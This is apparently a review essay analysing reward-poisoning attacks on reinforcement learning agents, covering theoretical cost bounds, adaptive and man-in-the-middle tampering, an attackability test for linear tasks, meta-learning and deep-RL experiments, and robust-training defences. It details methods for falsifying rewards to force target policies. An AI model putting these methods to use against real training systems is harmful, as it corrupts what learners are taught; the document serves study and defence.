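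With no limit on the false rewards, this method forces any target policy on any learner whose regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$, at a cost of the same order up to logarithmic factors. An attacker who must learn the rewards during the attack can do nearly as well. But individual changes can be much larger than the rewards themselves. In runs of 100 steps with average rewards of at most 1, the bound on a single change is about 101.

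The proof also applies a regret bound to the false rewards, although the theorem states that bound for training without an attacker. If a learner's guarantee assumes rewards between 0 and 1, the guarantee might not hold after the learner receives a reward of −100.

### Rewards held between 0 and 1

Many tasks have a known range of rewards, so a value outside it is plainly false. Suppose an episode has two steps and every reward must lie between 0 and 1. In the first step, the target action gives a reward of 0.1 and leads to a state with a reward of 0.2. The other action leads to a state with a reward of 0.9.

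Rangi and colleagues let the attacker alter a reward only when the learner departs from the target policy. In this task, the non-target action leads to a second step where the agent has no choice and collects a reward of 0.9. Collecting it is not a departure, so the attacker cannot change it. The attacker can lower the non-target action's immediate reward only to 0, which leaves that action worth 0.9 in total. The target action is worth 0.3, so the learner still prefers the non-target action.

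Without the limit, the attacker could report a reward of −0.7. The other action would then look worth 0.2, and the target action would lead by 0.1. Any reported reward below −0.6 would put the target action ahead.

An attacker who can rewrite outgoing messages can also send the simulator the target action when the learner picks the other one. The simulator then returns a reward of 0.1 and moves to the state where the reward is 0.2. If the attacker passes both rewards on unchanged, both actions appear to be worth 0.3, and the learner has no reason to prefer either. If the attacker also reports 0 in place of the 0.1, the other action appears to be worth 0.2, so the learner prefers the target action. Every reward the learner receives is within the normal range.

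Rangi and colleagues prove the general result with a similar task. Their target policy yields a reward of 0.25 in each of two steps, 0.5 in total, while departing from it leads to a reward of 0.6 that the attacker cannot change. Changing rewards alone fails, and replacing actions alone can at best produce a tie. Doing both works in every task where the target actions have positive average rewards. The attacker replaces any other action with the target action and reports a reward of 0, which requires no knowledge of the task.

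The cost is again of order $\sqrt{T}$, divided by the smallest average reward of any target action. In the two-step case that reward is 0.1. If it were 0.01, the bound would be ten times higher, because a reported reward of 0 would be only slightly lower than the true one. No attack can succeed against every learner of this kind at a cost below order $\sqrt{T}$, since a learner built to tolerate corruption can withstand any smaller attack. But the combined attack needs control of both directions of the link. It also leaves a different kind of false record from reward tampering, because the learner stores actions that the simulator never executed.

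The impossibility result for reward changes depends on the rule that the attacker may not change the rewards for target actions. The rule exists because the learner ends up following the target policy in nearly every run, so changing those rewards would add an attack cost proportional to $T$. That reasoning doesn't apply to states the target policy never reaches. If every run of the two-step task starts in the same state, the learner sees the 0.9 only after departing from the target policy. An attacker who broke the rule and also replaced the 0.9 with 0 would make the other action in the starting state look worthless, and would add to the attack cost only in the few runs where the learner departs.

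The obstacle is real if following the target policy sometimes leads to the high-reward state anyway, for example because some runs start next to it. The attacker would then have to tamper with rewards in a constant share of runs to hide the 0.9.

### Limits on the size of each change

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* studies an attacker who can change each reward by at most Δ, with no limit on the total change. The victim uses Q-learning with a separate estimate for each state and action. The attacker knows the task and the algorithm, and sees the victim's Q-values throughout training.

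Adding Δ to every reward raises each Q-value by Δ/(1 − γ), and subtracting Δ lowers it by the same amount. Whatever the attacker does in between, the agent's estimates therefore end up within Δ/(1 − γ) of the true values. By pushing one action up and another down, the attacker can close a lead of at most 2Δ/(1 − γ). If the best action in some state leads the target action by more than that, the attack must fail. With one target action per state, the threshold is

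$$\Delta_2=\frac{1-\gamma}{2}\,\max_s\big[Q^*(s,\pi^*(s))-Q^*(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\big]$$

where $Q^*$ holds the true values under the best policy $\pi^*$. A second and possibly lower threshold, Δ₁, replaces the largest lead over the target action with the smallest lead over any runner-up. If Δ is below Δ₁, the agent learns the best policy despite the attack. Between Δ₁ and Δ₂ the attacker may do some damage but cannot make the target policy stick.

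The paper also gives a threshold above which an attack can succeed:

$$\Delta_3=\frac{1+\gamma}{2}\,\max_s\big[Q^*(s,\pi^*(s))-Q^*(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\big]$$

To force a target policy, the attacker picks new Q-values, raising those of the target actions by $x$ and lowering the others by $x$. The reward that produces a given Q-value is that Q-value minus γ times the value of the next state. Both values can move by up to $x$, so the reward changes by at most $(1+\gamma)x$. If the attacker can change each reward by at most Δ, it can set $x=\Delta/(1+\gamma)$, which closes a lead of up to $2\Delta/(1+\gamma)$ over a target action.

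At γ = 0.9, Δ₃ is nineteen times Δ₂, and the wide range between them has no proof either way. The paper's main example is a corridor of five states. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, reaching the goal at the right end gives 1, and the attacker wants the agent to keep hitting the wall at the left end. The Q-value of moving right is about 0.139 higher than that of hitting the wall, so Δ₁ and Δ₂ are both 0.0069 and Δ₃ is 0.132.

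In the experiments, every attack tested still worked with a limit of 0.1, so the true boundary in this corridor is lower than Δ₃. However, the theorems assume step sizes that shrink towards zero, while the experimental agent kept a step size of 0.9. With a step size that large, a single false reward could move one of the agent's estimates most of the way to the value calculated from that reward.

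As a defense, the paper recommends that designers choose rewards that put the best action far ahead of the rest. Multiplying every reward by ten would raise all three thresholds tenfold, but this would help only if the attacker's limit did not also grow.

A limit on the size of each change also affects which rewards an attacker should alter. Suppose the reward is 1 for A and 0.8 for B, and no change may exceed 0.15. Lowering A's reward to 0.85 still leaves it above B's, but if the attacker also raises B's reward to 0.95, B leads by 0.1. The attacker then has to tamper in every round, and the changes total 1,500 over 10,000 rounds, compared with 50 when changes of 0.5 were allowed.

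*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* measures an attack's cost as the number of rounds in which the agent's Q-values do not yet favour the target policy. This captures how quickly the attack works, but not how much tampering it takes.

### Attacks that react to the learner

How quickly an attack works depends on what information the attacker can use to change rewards. A non-adaptive attack bases each change only on the current state, the action and the next state, while an adaptive attack also uses what the agent has learned so far.

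Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, study non-adaptive attacks on costs, which an agent tries to minimise, rather than on rewards. They treat corrupted signals as deliberate deception, whereas related work had treated them as accidents. Their theory describes how falsified costs degrade what the agent learns.

Each change the attacker makes to the costs depends only on the state and the action, so the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process with different costs, and Q-learning converges as usual. An attacker who knows the task can work out the result beforehand by solving the altered problem.

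However, the attacker has to wait for the agent to discover the altered rewards by itself. An agent that explores by taking occasional random actions may need a number of steps exponential in the number of states to try every action in every state. The bound for the non-adaptive attack in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* can therefore also grow exponentially.

The paper's adaptive attack instead steers the agent to one target state at a time, starting with the one farthest from the beginning of the run. At each step, the attacker rewards the agent just enough to make it prefer the action that leads toward that state. Once the agent has learned the target action there, the attacker moves on to the next target state without undoing what the agent has learned. If there are few target states, the number of steps the attack takes grows only polynomially with the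 total number of states.

The attack needs large changes to the reward because each update moves the agent's estimate only part of the way towards the new reward. Suppose the agent values the wrong action at 0.5, and an update with the true reward would value the target action at 0.2. To put the target action ahead by 0.01, the attacker has to raise that second value by 0.31. This requires adding 0.34 to the reward if the step size is 0.9, and 3.1 if it is 0.1.

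In the five-state corridor, the non-adaptive attack with a limit of 0.2 left the agent off target in an average of 9,430 of 100,000 rounds. The adaptive attack with a limit of 1 needed 30.4 rounds. Part of that difference comes from the larger limit. A fairer test used a limit of 2 for every attack, in corridors of 3 to 12 states. The time needed grew exponentially with corridor length for the non-adaptive attack and linearly for the adaptive attack. At a limit of 0.1, the adaptive attack had no advantage.

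An attacker can also train a second reinforcement learning agent to choose the reward changes. When this agent started from the hand-designed adaptive attack, it reduced the number of rounds from 30.4 to 13. On a grid of 100 states, it cut the time for one target policy from about 1,000 steps to 500. An agent trained from scratch did not achieve all the target actions in any of four tests.

The adaptive attack requires the agent's current Q-values, which do not normally cross the link. With simple Q-learning, an attacker on the link who knew the initial Q-values, the step sizes and the discount factor could reconstruct the current Q-values by repeating the agent's calculations, since each update follows from the previous values and the latest sample.

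### A test for cheap attacks

The thresholds for Q-learning assume that the agent keeps a separate estimate for every state-action pair. Most practical learners generalise, so what they learn about one action affects what they expect from similar ones. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues study this in linear Markov decision processes, where a vector of $d$ numbers, $\phi(s,a)$, describes each state-action pair. The reward at step $h$ is the inner product of these features with a parameter vector $\theta_h$, and the probabilities of the next state are also linear in the features. A task with a separate entry for every pair is a special case.

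They call a task attackable if an attacker can make any no-regret learner follow the target policy in all but a vanishing share of runs, at a total cost that grows more slowly than $T$. To decide whether a task is attackable, they look for false reward parameters $\theta^\dagger$ that put the target policy as far ahead as possible:

$$\epsilon^*=\max_{\epsilon,\;\theta^\dagger}\ \epsilon$$

subject to

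$$Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\ \ge\ \epsilon+Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,a)$$

$$\phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\cdot\theta^\dagger_h=\phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\cdot\theta_h$$

$$\|\theta^\dagger_h\|\le\sqrt d$$

The constraints apply at every step, and the first two cover every state that the target policy can reach at that step. The first requires the target action to beat every other action $a$ by at least $\epsilon$ in total value. The equality leaves the rewards for target actions unchanged, so the attacker doesn't alter any rewards while the learner follows the target policy. The last constraint stops the attacker from using arbitrarily large rewards.

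The Q-values are linear in $\theta^\dagger$, so this is a convex program, which standard software solves reliably. Its optimal value $\epsilon^*$, called the gap, is the largest margin by which the attacker can make the target action's Q-value exceed that of every other action in all relevant states. If the gap is positive, the attacker reports rewards computed from $\theta^\dagger$ whenever the learner departs from the target policy, and by the regret argument, the cost stays low. If the gap is zero or negative, the task is not attackable, and the paper calls it intrinsically robust.

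A choice between two actions shows how features can protect a learner. Let the true parameters be (1, 0). The target action, B, has features (0.4, 0), so its reward is 0.4. The other action, A, has a reward of 0.8 in all three rows of the table, but its features differ from row to row.

| Features of A | Lowest reward the attacker can make A appear to pay | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | −0.4 |
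| (0.8, 0.1) | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| (0.8, 0.5) | 0.3 | +0.1 |

B's honest rewards fix the first parameter at 1. The length limit then lets the attacker lower the second parameter to −1 but no further. In the top row, A has twice as much of the same feature as B. The learner receives honest rewards for B in almost every round and infers from them that A's reward must be 0.8. A few false rewards for A cannot outweigh that evidence, so the learner keeps returning to A and the attacker has to keep tampering with its rewards. In the bottom row, A has enough of a feature B lacks that the attacker can make A's low rewards look like the effect of that feature.

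This protection depends on both the learner and the task. A learner that ignored the features and averaged the rewards of each action separately would estimate A's reward as 0 if the attacker reported 0, even in the top row, so the attack would succeed with little tampering. A task counts as robust if at least one no-regret learner resists the attack. The proof uses only LSVI-UCB, which fits a linear model of the Q-values and adds a bonus for rarely tried actions. It modifies the algorithm by adding a penalty on large parameters and increasing that penalty during training. The modified version has a guaranteed regret of order $T^{3/4}$. Ignoring constants, this is about 1,000 for 10,000 runs, compared with 100 for $\sqrt{T}$.

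Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues present both the Q-learning threshold and the two-step impossibility result as special cases of their test, but neither fits exactly. They replace the length limit with a limit of Δ on each change and give the gap as $2(\Delta-\Delta_3)/(1+\gamma)$. For the agent with rewards of 1 and 0.8 and a limit of 0.15, Δ₃ is 0.1 and the formula gives a gap of 0.1. But the attack behind Δ₃ raises the rewards for target actions, which the program's constraints don't allow. Under those constraints, the attacker can only lower A's reward to 0.85, and the gap is −0.05.

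For the task of Rangi and colleagues, they report a gap of −0.1, which is 0.5 minus 0.6. This result requires rewards to stay between 0 and 1, whereas the length limit alone would allow a false reward below −1. It also requires the target policy to visit the state with the 0.6 in some runs. If the policy never visits that state, the program lets the attacker change the rewards there freely, and the task counts as attackable.

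### The test on benchmark tasks

Realistic tasks are rarely linear, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used CTRL to learn features under which a task is approximately linear. CTRL learns somewhat different features each time it runs, so the same task can be classified as attackable in one run and robust in another. The team collected 100 learned representations classified as attackable and 100 classified as robust, then attacked a learner in each for up to 20,000 runs to check whether the classification was correct.

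They used two signs of success. The first was that tampering tapered off, meaning that its running total stayed below a straight line fitted to the first 500 time steps. The second was that the learner showed the target behaviour. The target was to run backwards in Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot; to climb the wrong hill in MountainCar; to hold the pendulum sideways instead of upright in Pendulum; and to stay away from the goal in FrozenLake, a small grid. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each sign matched the verdict.

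| Task | Attackable: tampering tapered off | Attackable: target behaviour appeared | Robust: tampering did not taper off | Robust: target behaviour did not appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 100% | 98% | 100% | 93% |
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The verdict "attackable" was almost always right, but "robust" was less dependable, and wrongly judging a system robust is the worse error for a defender. In MountainCar, the learner showed the target behaviour in 12% of the cases where the attack should have failed.

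The percentages describe learned representations, and the paper says there may be no guarantee for the original task, so an engineer cannot conclude from them that Half-Cheetah, for example, is safe or unsafe. The team also stopped CTRL early and tuned its settings by hand until they had enough cases with each verdict. If the robust cases came from poorer representations, some learners may have missed the target behaviour because they learned badly in general, rather than because the cases were robust. In FrozenLake, the measure of success is also weak, since an agent that has learned nothing will usually fail to reach the goal too.

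A separate experiment tested how errors in the inputs affect the verdict. The team generated artificial linear tasks with 20 states, 5 actions and 10 features, and added random noise to the reward parameters. With noise of standard deviation 0.2, the verdict stayed the same in at least 98% of the tasks with a gap above 0.1 or below −0.1, but in only 60% of those with a gap closer to zero. Noise in the transition probabilities never changed a verdict, but even a little noise in the features often did. In realistic tasks CTRL has to estimate the features, so the test is most sensitive to the input that an engineer is least likely to know exactly.

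## Experiments on agents that learn to adapt to new tasks

Li, Lei and Zhu tested their attacks on two standard tasks for meta reinforcement learning: a point that has to find a goal on a plane, and half-cheetah, a simulated robot that has to run at a given speed. Training lasted 1,000 iterations, with the attacker on the link between the simulator and the learner. Each trained starting policy then adapted to new tasks on unaltered rewards, without the attacker. The returns therefore measure the damage that remains in the starting policy after the tampering stops.

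Rewards in both tasks are penalties, so a return closer to zero is better. In navigation, the policy trained without an attack returned about −11 after one adaptation step, while Li and colleagues report about −30 and −299 for attacked policies. In half-cheetah, the return was about −63 without an attack and −129 and −101 with one. They conclude that an attacker can do significant damage with minor effort. The navigation attacks did serious damage, but they changed the rewards by very large amounts. Some half-cheetah attacks made only very small changes, and it is doubtful that these caused the damage.

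### Reading the returns

In the navigation task, the point starts at the centre of a square and the goal lies at a random position inside it, with each coordinate between −0.5 and 0.5. At every step the learner receives a penalty, which Li and colleagues define as the squared distance to the goal. *Curriculum in Gradient-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Mehta, Deleu and colleagues, 2020) describes the same task with a penalty proportional to the unsquared distance.

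The difference matters for judging the smaller of the two losses. A point that never moved would be 0.38 from the goal on average, so its return over 100 steps would be about −38 under the plain distance. Its average squared distance would be 0.167, for a return of about −17. An attacked policy with a return of −30 is therefore slightly better than standing still under the plain distance, but much worse under the squared distance. Under the squared distance, even the unattacked policy, at −11, would improve on standing still by only a third. That would be a poor result for a task this easy, so the program probably used the plain distance.

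A return of −299 is very poor on either definition. Under the plain distance, the point is on average 3 units from its goal, although no goal is more than 0.71 from where it started, so it has left the square. Finn and colleagues, who introduced the task, limit movement to 0.1 per step along each axis, so a point that moved diagonally away from its goal at full speed would return about −700. The policy at −299 behaves roughly as one would expect of an agent that had learned to collect reward for being far from its goal.

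For half-cheetah, Finn and colleagues drew target speeds between 0 and 2, ran each episode for 200 steps, and penalized the gap between actual and target speed at each step. A robot that ignored its target and always ran at speed 1 would be off by 0.5 on average and return about −100, leaving aside a small penalty for effort. An attacked policy that returns −101 would therefore have lost roughly all the benefit of adaptation, and one that returns −129 would do worse than a robot that never adapts.

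Li and colleagues also tested the policies after a second adaptation step. For the unattacked half-cheetah policy, the second step improved the score of −63 by only one or two points. The paper gives two figures for this benchmark, −61.86 and −61.04, but the discrepancy is too small to affect any conclusion about the attacks.

### How large the changes were

The attacks reached multipliers including −0.24, −12.96 and −39.56 in navigation, and 1.11 and 0.98 in half-cheetah. The table shows the result of applying each multiplier to a single run whose untampered return would equal the unattacked policy's return after adaptation.

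| Task | Multiplier δ | Honest return | Return the learner receives | Total size of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | −0.24 | −11 | 2.6 | 13.6 |
| Navigation | −12.96 | −11 | 143 | 154 |
| Navigation | −39.56 | −11 | 435 | 446 |
| Half-cheetah | 1.11 | −63 | −69.9 | 6.9 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.98 | −63 | −61.7 | 1.3 |

I would not call any of the navigation attacks minor. All three reverse the goal of the task, and the largest also makes the rewards about forty times as big. An attacker who can use a multiplier of −39.56 has effectively no budget limit. The tampering would also be easy to notice, since unaltered rewards in this task are never above zero and a negative multiplier makes every penalty positive. Even −0.24, which shrinks the rewards to about a quarter of their size, would produce impossible values from the first altered sample.

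The half-cheetah multipliers fit the description much better if effort means the size of the changes rather than their number, because the attacker rescales every reward in the batches they tamper with. With the 20 tasks per iteration that Finn and colleagues used for navigation, 1,000 iterations contain up to 40 million inner rewards.

"Minor effort" can also refer to the attacker's own work. Neither attack scheme needs extra simulator runs, so in that respect the attack takes little computation, whatever multiplier it ends up with. But a multiplier of −39.56 is still not a small change.

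The final multiplier also doesn't measure how much the attacker tampered earlier in training. The attacker adjusts δ as training proceeds, so an attack that ended at 0.98 may have used values further from 1. A plot of δ over all 1,000 iterations, next to the learner's return, would show the attacker's effort better than the final value does.

### Why would a 2% change do so much harm?

If the attacker tampers with the inner batch at δ = 0.98, each adaptation step is 2% shorter during training than after it. For this alone to lower the return from −63 to −101, the policy would have to perform well at 98% of the step and lose 38 points over the last 2%, for many different target speeds at once. At that rate, a whole step would change the return by 1,900 points, in a task where a robot that stands still loses only about 200.

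An honest engineer could cause the same mismatch by setting the step size 2% too low, and nobody tunes a step size that finely. Finn and colleagues halved theirs after the first step when they tested their policies, and found that this improved the results. If a 2% mismatch really cost half the performance, practitioners would run into it constantly without any attacker. (A multiplier of 1.11 is a less extreme case, but an 11% error in a step size is also well within what engineers live with.)

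Tampering with the outer batch explains even less. Mehta and colleagues, who ran their experiments on code that Deleu wrote with a colleague, state that the outer update uses trust region policy optimisation, or TRPO. This method fixes in advance how far one update may move the policy. If $g$ is the gradient, $F$ a matrix that measures how strongly each parameter affects the policy's action probabilities, and $\kappa$ the permitted change, the update is

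$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\sqrt{\frac{2\kappa}{g^{\top}F^{-1}g}}\;F^{-1}g$$

Multiplying all the outer rewards by a positive δ turns $g$ into $\delta g$. The factor appears once in $F^{-1}g$ and once in the square root in the denominator, so it cancels. TRPO then checks the update and may shorten it, but a positive multiplier doesn't change the outcome of that check. Outer multipliers of 0.98 and 1.11 should therefore have the same effect on a learner of this kind. If δ is negative, its size cancels but its sign remains, so −0.24 and −39.56 would have the same effect on the outer update.

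If the program normalises advantages within each batch, the effect on the inner batch also disappears, and neither half-cheetah multiplier should do anything. Checking how the program computes advantages would settle this, and is worth doing before relying on the half-cheetah results.

The remaining explanation is that training is erratic. Any small disturbance early on, whether from an attacker or a different random seed, can lead a long training run to a different final policy. A 2% change in the rewards could then coincide with a much worse result without being an especially effective way to cause one. That would still be harm of a sort, but a random disturbance of the same size would be as likely to help as to hurt.

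Two tests would separate these explanations. The first is to let the attacked policy adapt with a step 2% shorter than normal, as it did in training. If the return recovers to about −63, the mismatch in step length caused the damage. If it stays near −101, the policy was bad even without the mismatch. The second test is to train an honest learner several times with the shorter step and see how often it fails.

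### One trained policy for each result

Li and colleagues tested each trained policy with ten random seeds, so the spread of the ten results shows how much the return depends on the tasks and runs drawn for the test. It doesn't show how much the return would change if the training were repeated, which we need to know to judge what an attack does to training. Even if an attack had no effect, a single attacked run would do worse than a single honest run half the time.

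Mehta and colleagues give an idea of how large that variation can be. They trained navigation policies without an attacker, using five seeds for each range of goals, and counted how many runs converged.

| Range of each goal coordinate | Training runs that converged |
|---|---|
| −0.3 to 0.3 | 3 of 5 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 (standard) | 5 of 5 |
| −1 to 1 | 2 of 5 |
| −2 to 2 | 1 of 5 |

All five runs on the standard range converged, which makes it less likely that the navigation results of Li and colleagues are accidents. Five successes can't rule that out, since they are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. But the navigation results also have a clear mechanism. A reversed reward should produce an agent that runs away from its goal, and such an agent might get a return of −299.

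For half-cheetah, there is neither a convincing mechanism nor a set of repeated training runs. The table above shows that small changes to the task can make this kind of learner fail even without an attack, and the same is probably true of half-cheetah, which is a much harder control problem. With only one policy for each condition, the drop from −63 to −101 or −129 could equally be an effect of the attack or an unlucky run.

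It would also help to compare returns before and after adaptation. Mehta and colleagues call it negative adaptation when a policy gets worse as it adapts. A starting policy trained on reversed inner rewards should show this clearly, because it has learned to improve after steps in the wrong direction. An undertrained policy would perform poorly before adaptation and improve a little afterwards.

### Inconsistencies in the paper

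Several details in the paper are inconsistent. A figure caption gives the multiplier −12.96 for one attack, but the appendix table lists it for another, so readers can't tell from the paper how much tampering went with which loss for those two attacks. One half-cheetah multiplier appears as both 0.967 and 0.98. The change is tiny either way (3.3% or 2%), though the first is about two thirds larger.

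A more serious problem is that the update has a plus sign in one of Li and colleagues' two algorithms for the attack and a minus sign in the other. An attacker who wants to lower the return has to move δ against the gradient of the return, which requires a minus. A plus would be correct if the formula used the gradient of the loss, but otherwise the attacker would be adjusting δ to help the learner.

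The attack could appear to work even with the wrong sign. In the two-task example from the theory, an attacker who climbed from δ = 1 would stop at δ = 1.25, where the learner scores perfectly during training but is still slightly worse off afterwards.

With outer rewards, the wrong sign could even do more damage than the right one. Suppose the attacker applies the minimax objective directly to the outer batch and so tries to lower δ times the honest return. Honest returns are negative in both tasks, so the product falls when δ rises, and a larger positive δ leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. An attacker using the opposite sign would push δ below zero and reverse the task. Large negative multipliers in navigation therefore don't prove that the attacker followed the published objective, and only the code can show which update produced them.

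### Code, versions and later work

Li, Lei and Zhu released their code in *Attack MetaRL*. It adapts Deleu's *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Reinforcement Learning in PyTorch* (2018), a program written to reproduce the experiments of Finn and colleagues. Using an established program as the victim is a strength, because the attackers did not build the learner to be weak.

The release has separate training scripts for the intermittent and the persistent attack. The instructions call for training every policy, attacked or not, with random seed 1 and testing each on 10 batches of 20 tasks, as Deleu recommends. Sharing a seed doesn't by itself make the comparison fair, because once the first altered batch has changed the policy, the agent visits different states and the two training runs have little in common. The instructions contain no command for the robust-training trial.

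Repeating the experiments with several training seeds would be the obvious next step, and the navigation task is small enough that this would take little compute. No independent replication has appeared. Li and colleagues revised the paper once, in March 2023, but did not fix the inconsistencies, and they have not published a correction since.

The closest later work, *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025), concerns agents that adapt by reading a record of their recent experience, without updating their parameters. The attacker tampers with rewards at test time, while the agent is adapting, and the agent doesn't know whether anyone is interfering. Li and colleagues instead tamper with rewards during training and leave them intact during adaptation. A success or failure in one setting therefore can't confirm a result in the other.

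### Training against a simulated attacker

Li and colleagues also tried to turn the attack into a defence. The attack involves two step sizes, one for the learner's updates and one for the attacker's. In the attack, the learner moves fast and the attacker slowly. For robust training, they swap the two step sizes. A simulated attacker now moves fast and finds a damaging δ for the current policy, while the learner moves slowly and looks for a starting policy that holds up against it:

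$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\;V(\theta,\delta)$$

This is the attacker's problem with the order reversed. The learner commits first, and the simulated attacker responds.

Some of the robustly trained policies matched the benchmark trained on untampered rewards, others fell short of it, and in some cases the method failed. The results table leaves the returns blank for half-cheetah with tampering in both batches. These results support the abstract's statement that the minimax approach can help make meta reinforcement learning more robust, but they don't show that it does so reliably.

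This kind of robust training may not help, and it can do the same damage as an attack. Swapping the step sizes changes the outcome only if it matters whether the learner or the attacker moves first, and in some problems it doesn't. In the two-task example, a learner that prepares for any multiplier between 0.5 and 1.5 starts at 0.64, exactly where an attacker limited to that range would have pushed it, and its loss on untampered rewards more than doubles.

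The range of δ is also a problem. If it is narrow, the learner never prepares for the reversed rewards used in the navigation attacks. If it includes negative values, the learner has to find a starting policy that does well whether adaptation moves it towards the goal or away from it. The safest such policy hardly changes when it adapts, so it lacks the ability that meta-training was supposed to provide. A fast simulated attacker with a wide range could also push δ to extreme values before the learner could respond, which may be why the method failed in some cases.

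## Experiments on reward tampering in standard deep reinforcement learning

False rewards can also ruin an agent that learns a single task with a neural network. In experiments on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, altering 2% of the rewards cut the agent's best score from about 3,500 to 23. The attacker knew neither the learning algorithm nor how the robot moved. But the false rewards had to follow a consistent rule to do this much damage, and altering the same share at random times did far less harm. Experiments on language models show a similar difference between consistent and random errors.

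### Training on a consistent false task

*Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) studies an attacker who sees the state, action and reward at each training step and can change the reward. The attacker knows which states and actions are possible, but can't store or analyse the training history.

Unlike the attackers in the theory, such an attacker can't calculate the least tampering that would succeed, so they choose in advance a rule for falsifying rewards and apply it throughout. The learner then faces an ordinary task with a different reward function, and any competent algorithm will learn to do well at it.

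Xu and colleagues test two attacks, both based on a randomly generated policy that assigns an arbitrary action to every state. In the action evasion attack, the attacker subtracts a fixed amount from the reward whenever the agent takes the assigned action or one close to it. In a maze with a single route to the exit, the penalised direction is likely to be the right one at some junction, and the agent then never gets out. In an open maze, the agent would only take a detour. The action inducing attack works better there because the attacker penalises every action except the assigned one, so the agent learns to wander.

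Both attacks alter fewer rewards as the agent learns to avoid the penalised actions. In MountainCar, where a car has to climb out of a valley, agents rarely took these actions after the first few rounds of training.

For comparison, a third attacker changes rewards by a fixed amount at random times. On average, this shifts every reward by the same constant, so if all runs have the same length, the attack only adds noise.

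### Results on eight control tasks

Four of the tasks (CartPole, LunarLander, MountainCar and Acrobot) have a few discrete actions. The victims on these tasks were two variants of DQN, which estimates Q-values with a neural network. The other four tasks (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Swimmer) require continuous control of a simulated body, and the victims used DDPG, TD3, SAC or PPO. Each experiment had ten training runs, whereas Li, Lei and Zhu trained one policy per condition in their meta-learning experiments.

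The table shows the Hopper results by the share of the 600,000 training steps that the attacker could alter. Each score is for the best policy from any point in training, averaged over the ten runs. Without an attack, TD3 reached 3,502 and SAC 3,496.

| Algorithm and attack | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, random times | 3,580 | 3,524 | 3,482 | 3,021 |
| TD3, action evasion | 3,443 | 2,845 | 159 | 23 |
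| TD3, action inducing | 3,452 | 3,072 | 963 | 1,501 |
| SAC, random times | 3,468 | 3,414 | 3,355 | 3,492 |
| SAC, action evasion | 3,463 | 3,335 | 2,220 | 55 |
| SAC, action inducing | 3,397 | 3,489 | 2,224 | 2,901 |

Scoring the best policy is a strict test of an attack, because a score of 23 means the agent never learned to hop, even briefly. At 1%, action evasion had already ruined TD3, while SAC still averaged 2,220. The SAC runs varied much more at 1% than at other shares, so the attack may have ruined some and left others nearly intact. Action inducing did less harm at 2% than at 1%, but this may be chance because the runs varied so much.

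The attack is stronger than the 2% figure suggests. In Hopper, the best and worst policies differ by about 4 points per step, and each change was 25 points. Xu and colleagues also limited the total change in a run, and say they kept this limit below the difference between the best and worst returns. But their limit was higher than that difference in MountainCar (200 versus 100) and Acrobot (500 versus 400).

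The team based these limits on the scores of good policies, which they partly estimated by training agents on the unaltered task. An attacker without access to the task would have to guess how large the penalties should be. The guess matters because small penalties had little effect in the experiments, while penalties above a certain size all did about the same damage.

Reversing the sign of every reward is the simplest way to make an agent pursue the opposite goal, but it worked badly when the number of changes was limited. When the attacker could alter 1% of the training steps, TD3 still scored 3,157 on Hopper and SAC scored 3,521. The attacker has to alter every step to keep the false task consistent, so it reaches the limit in the first 1% of training and the learner has the other 99% to recover.

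Action evasion is much stronger when the attacker knows the task, since it can then penalise the actions of a good policy instead of arbitrary ones. On Swimmer with PPO, the average return during training fell from 30.07 to 14.75 when the attacker penalised the actions of a random policy, to 7.08 for a mediocre policy and to −2.16 for an expert one. An earlier attack that used knowledge of the victim's learning algorithm reduced the return only to 25.49 and took 52 times as long to compute. Both rules had little effect on one of the DQN variants on LunarLander.

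### Steering the agent towards a chosen policy

Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the method to force a target policy $\pi^\dagger$. The attacker subtracts an amount that grows with the distance $d$ between the agent's action and the target action:

$$\hat r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\Delta\,d\big(a,\pi^\dagger(s)\big)$$

The distance ranges from 0 to 1. With discrete actions it is either 0 or 1, so every wrong action receives the same penalty. With continuous actions, the penalty shrinks as the agent gets closer to the target, so the agent can learn which direction to move. A flat penalty outside a small neighbourhood of the target worked much worse, because it gives an agent far from the target no information about where the target is.

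The experiments used MountainCar, with Δ = 3 in the tests with a fixed budget, and HalfCheetah, with Δ = 50. The target policy was random, mediocre or expert. If the budget was not too small, the agents mostly chose actions close to the target policy's, and they often continued to after the budget ran out. By then they rarely tried other actions, so they were slow to discover that the penalties had stopped.

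In MountainCar, an attack that combined penalties with adding Δ to the reward for target actions needed far more tampering than one that used only penalties, as the theory predicts.

In HalfCheetah, the attack reduces the size of the reward changes but not their number. An agent with continuous actions almost never matches the target exactly, so the attacker changes practically every reward, mostly by small amounts. This attack would reach the 2022 limit on altered steps almost at once.

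### An unknown maze and a wireless controller

The attackers of 2022 and 2023 keep to a fixed rule. Li, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments*, let a man-in-the-middle improve the false rewards while the victim trains. The attacker also sometimes replaces the next state with another that could have followed. They look for the smallest changes that make the target action's Q-value exceed every other by a margin ε:

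$$\min\ \tfrac12\sum_{s,a}(\bar r_{s,a}-r_{s,a})^2+\tfrac{\rho}{2}\sum_{s,a}\delta_{s,a}^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \bar Q_{s,\pi^\dagger(s)}\ge\bar Q_{s,a}+\epsilon$$

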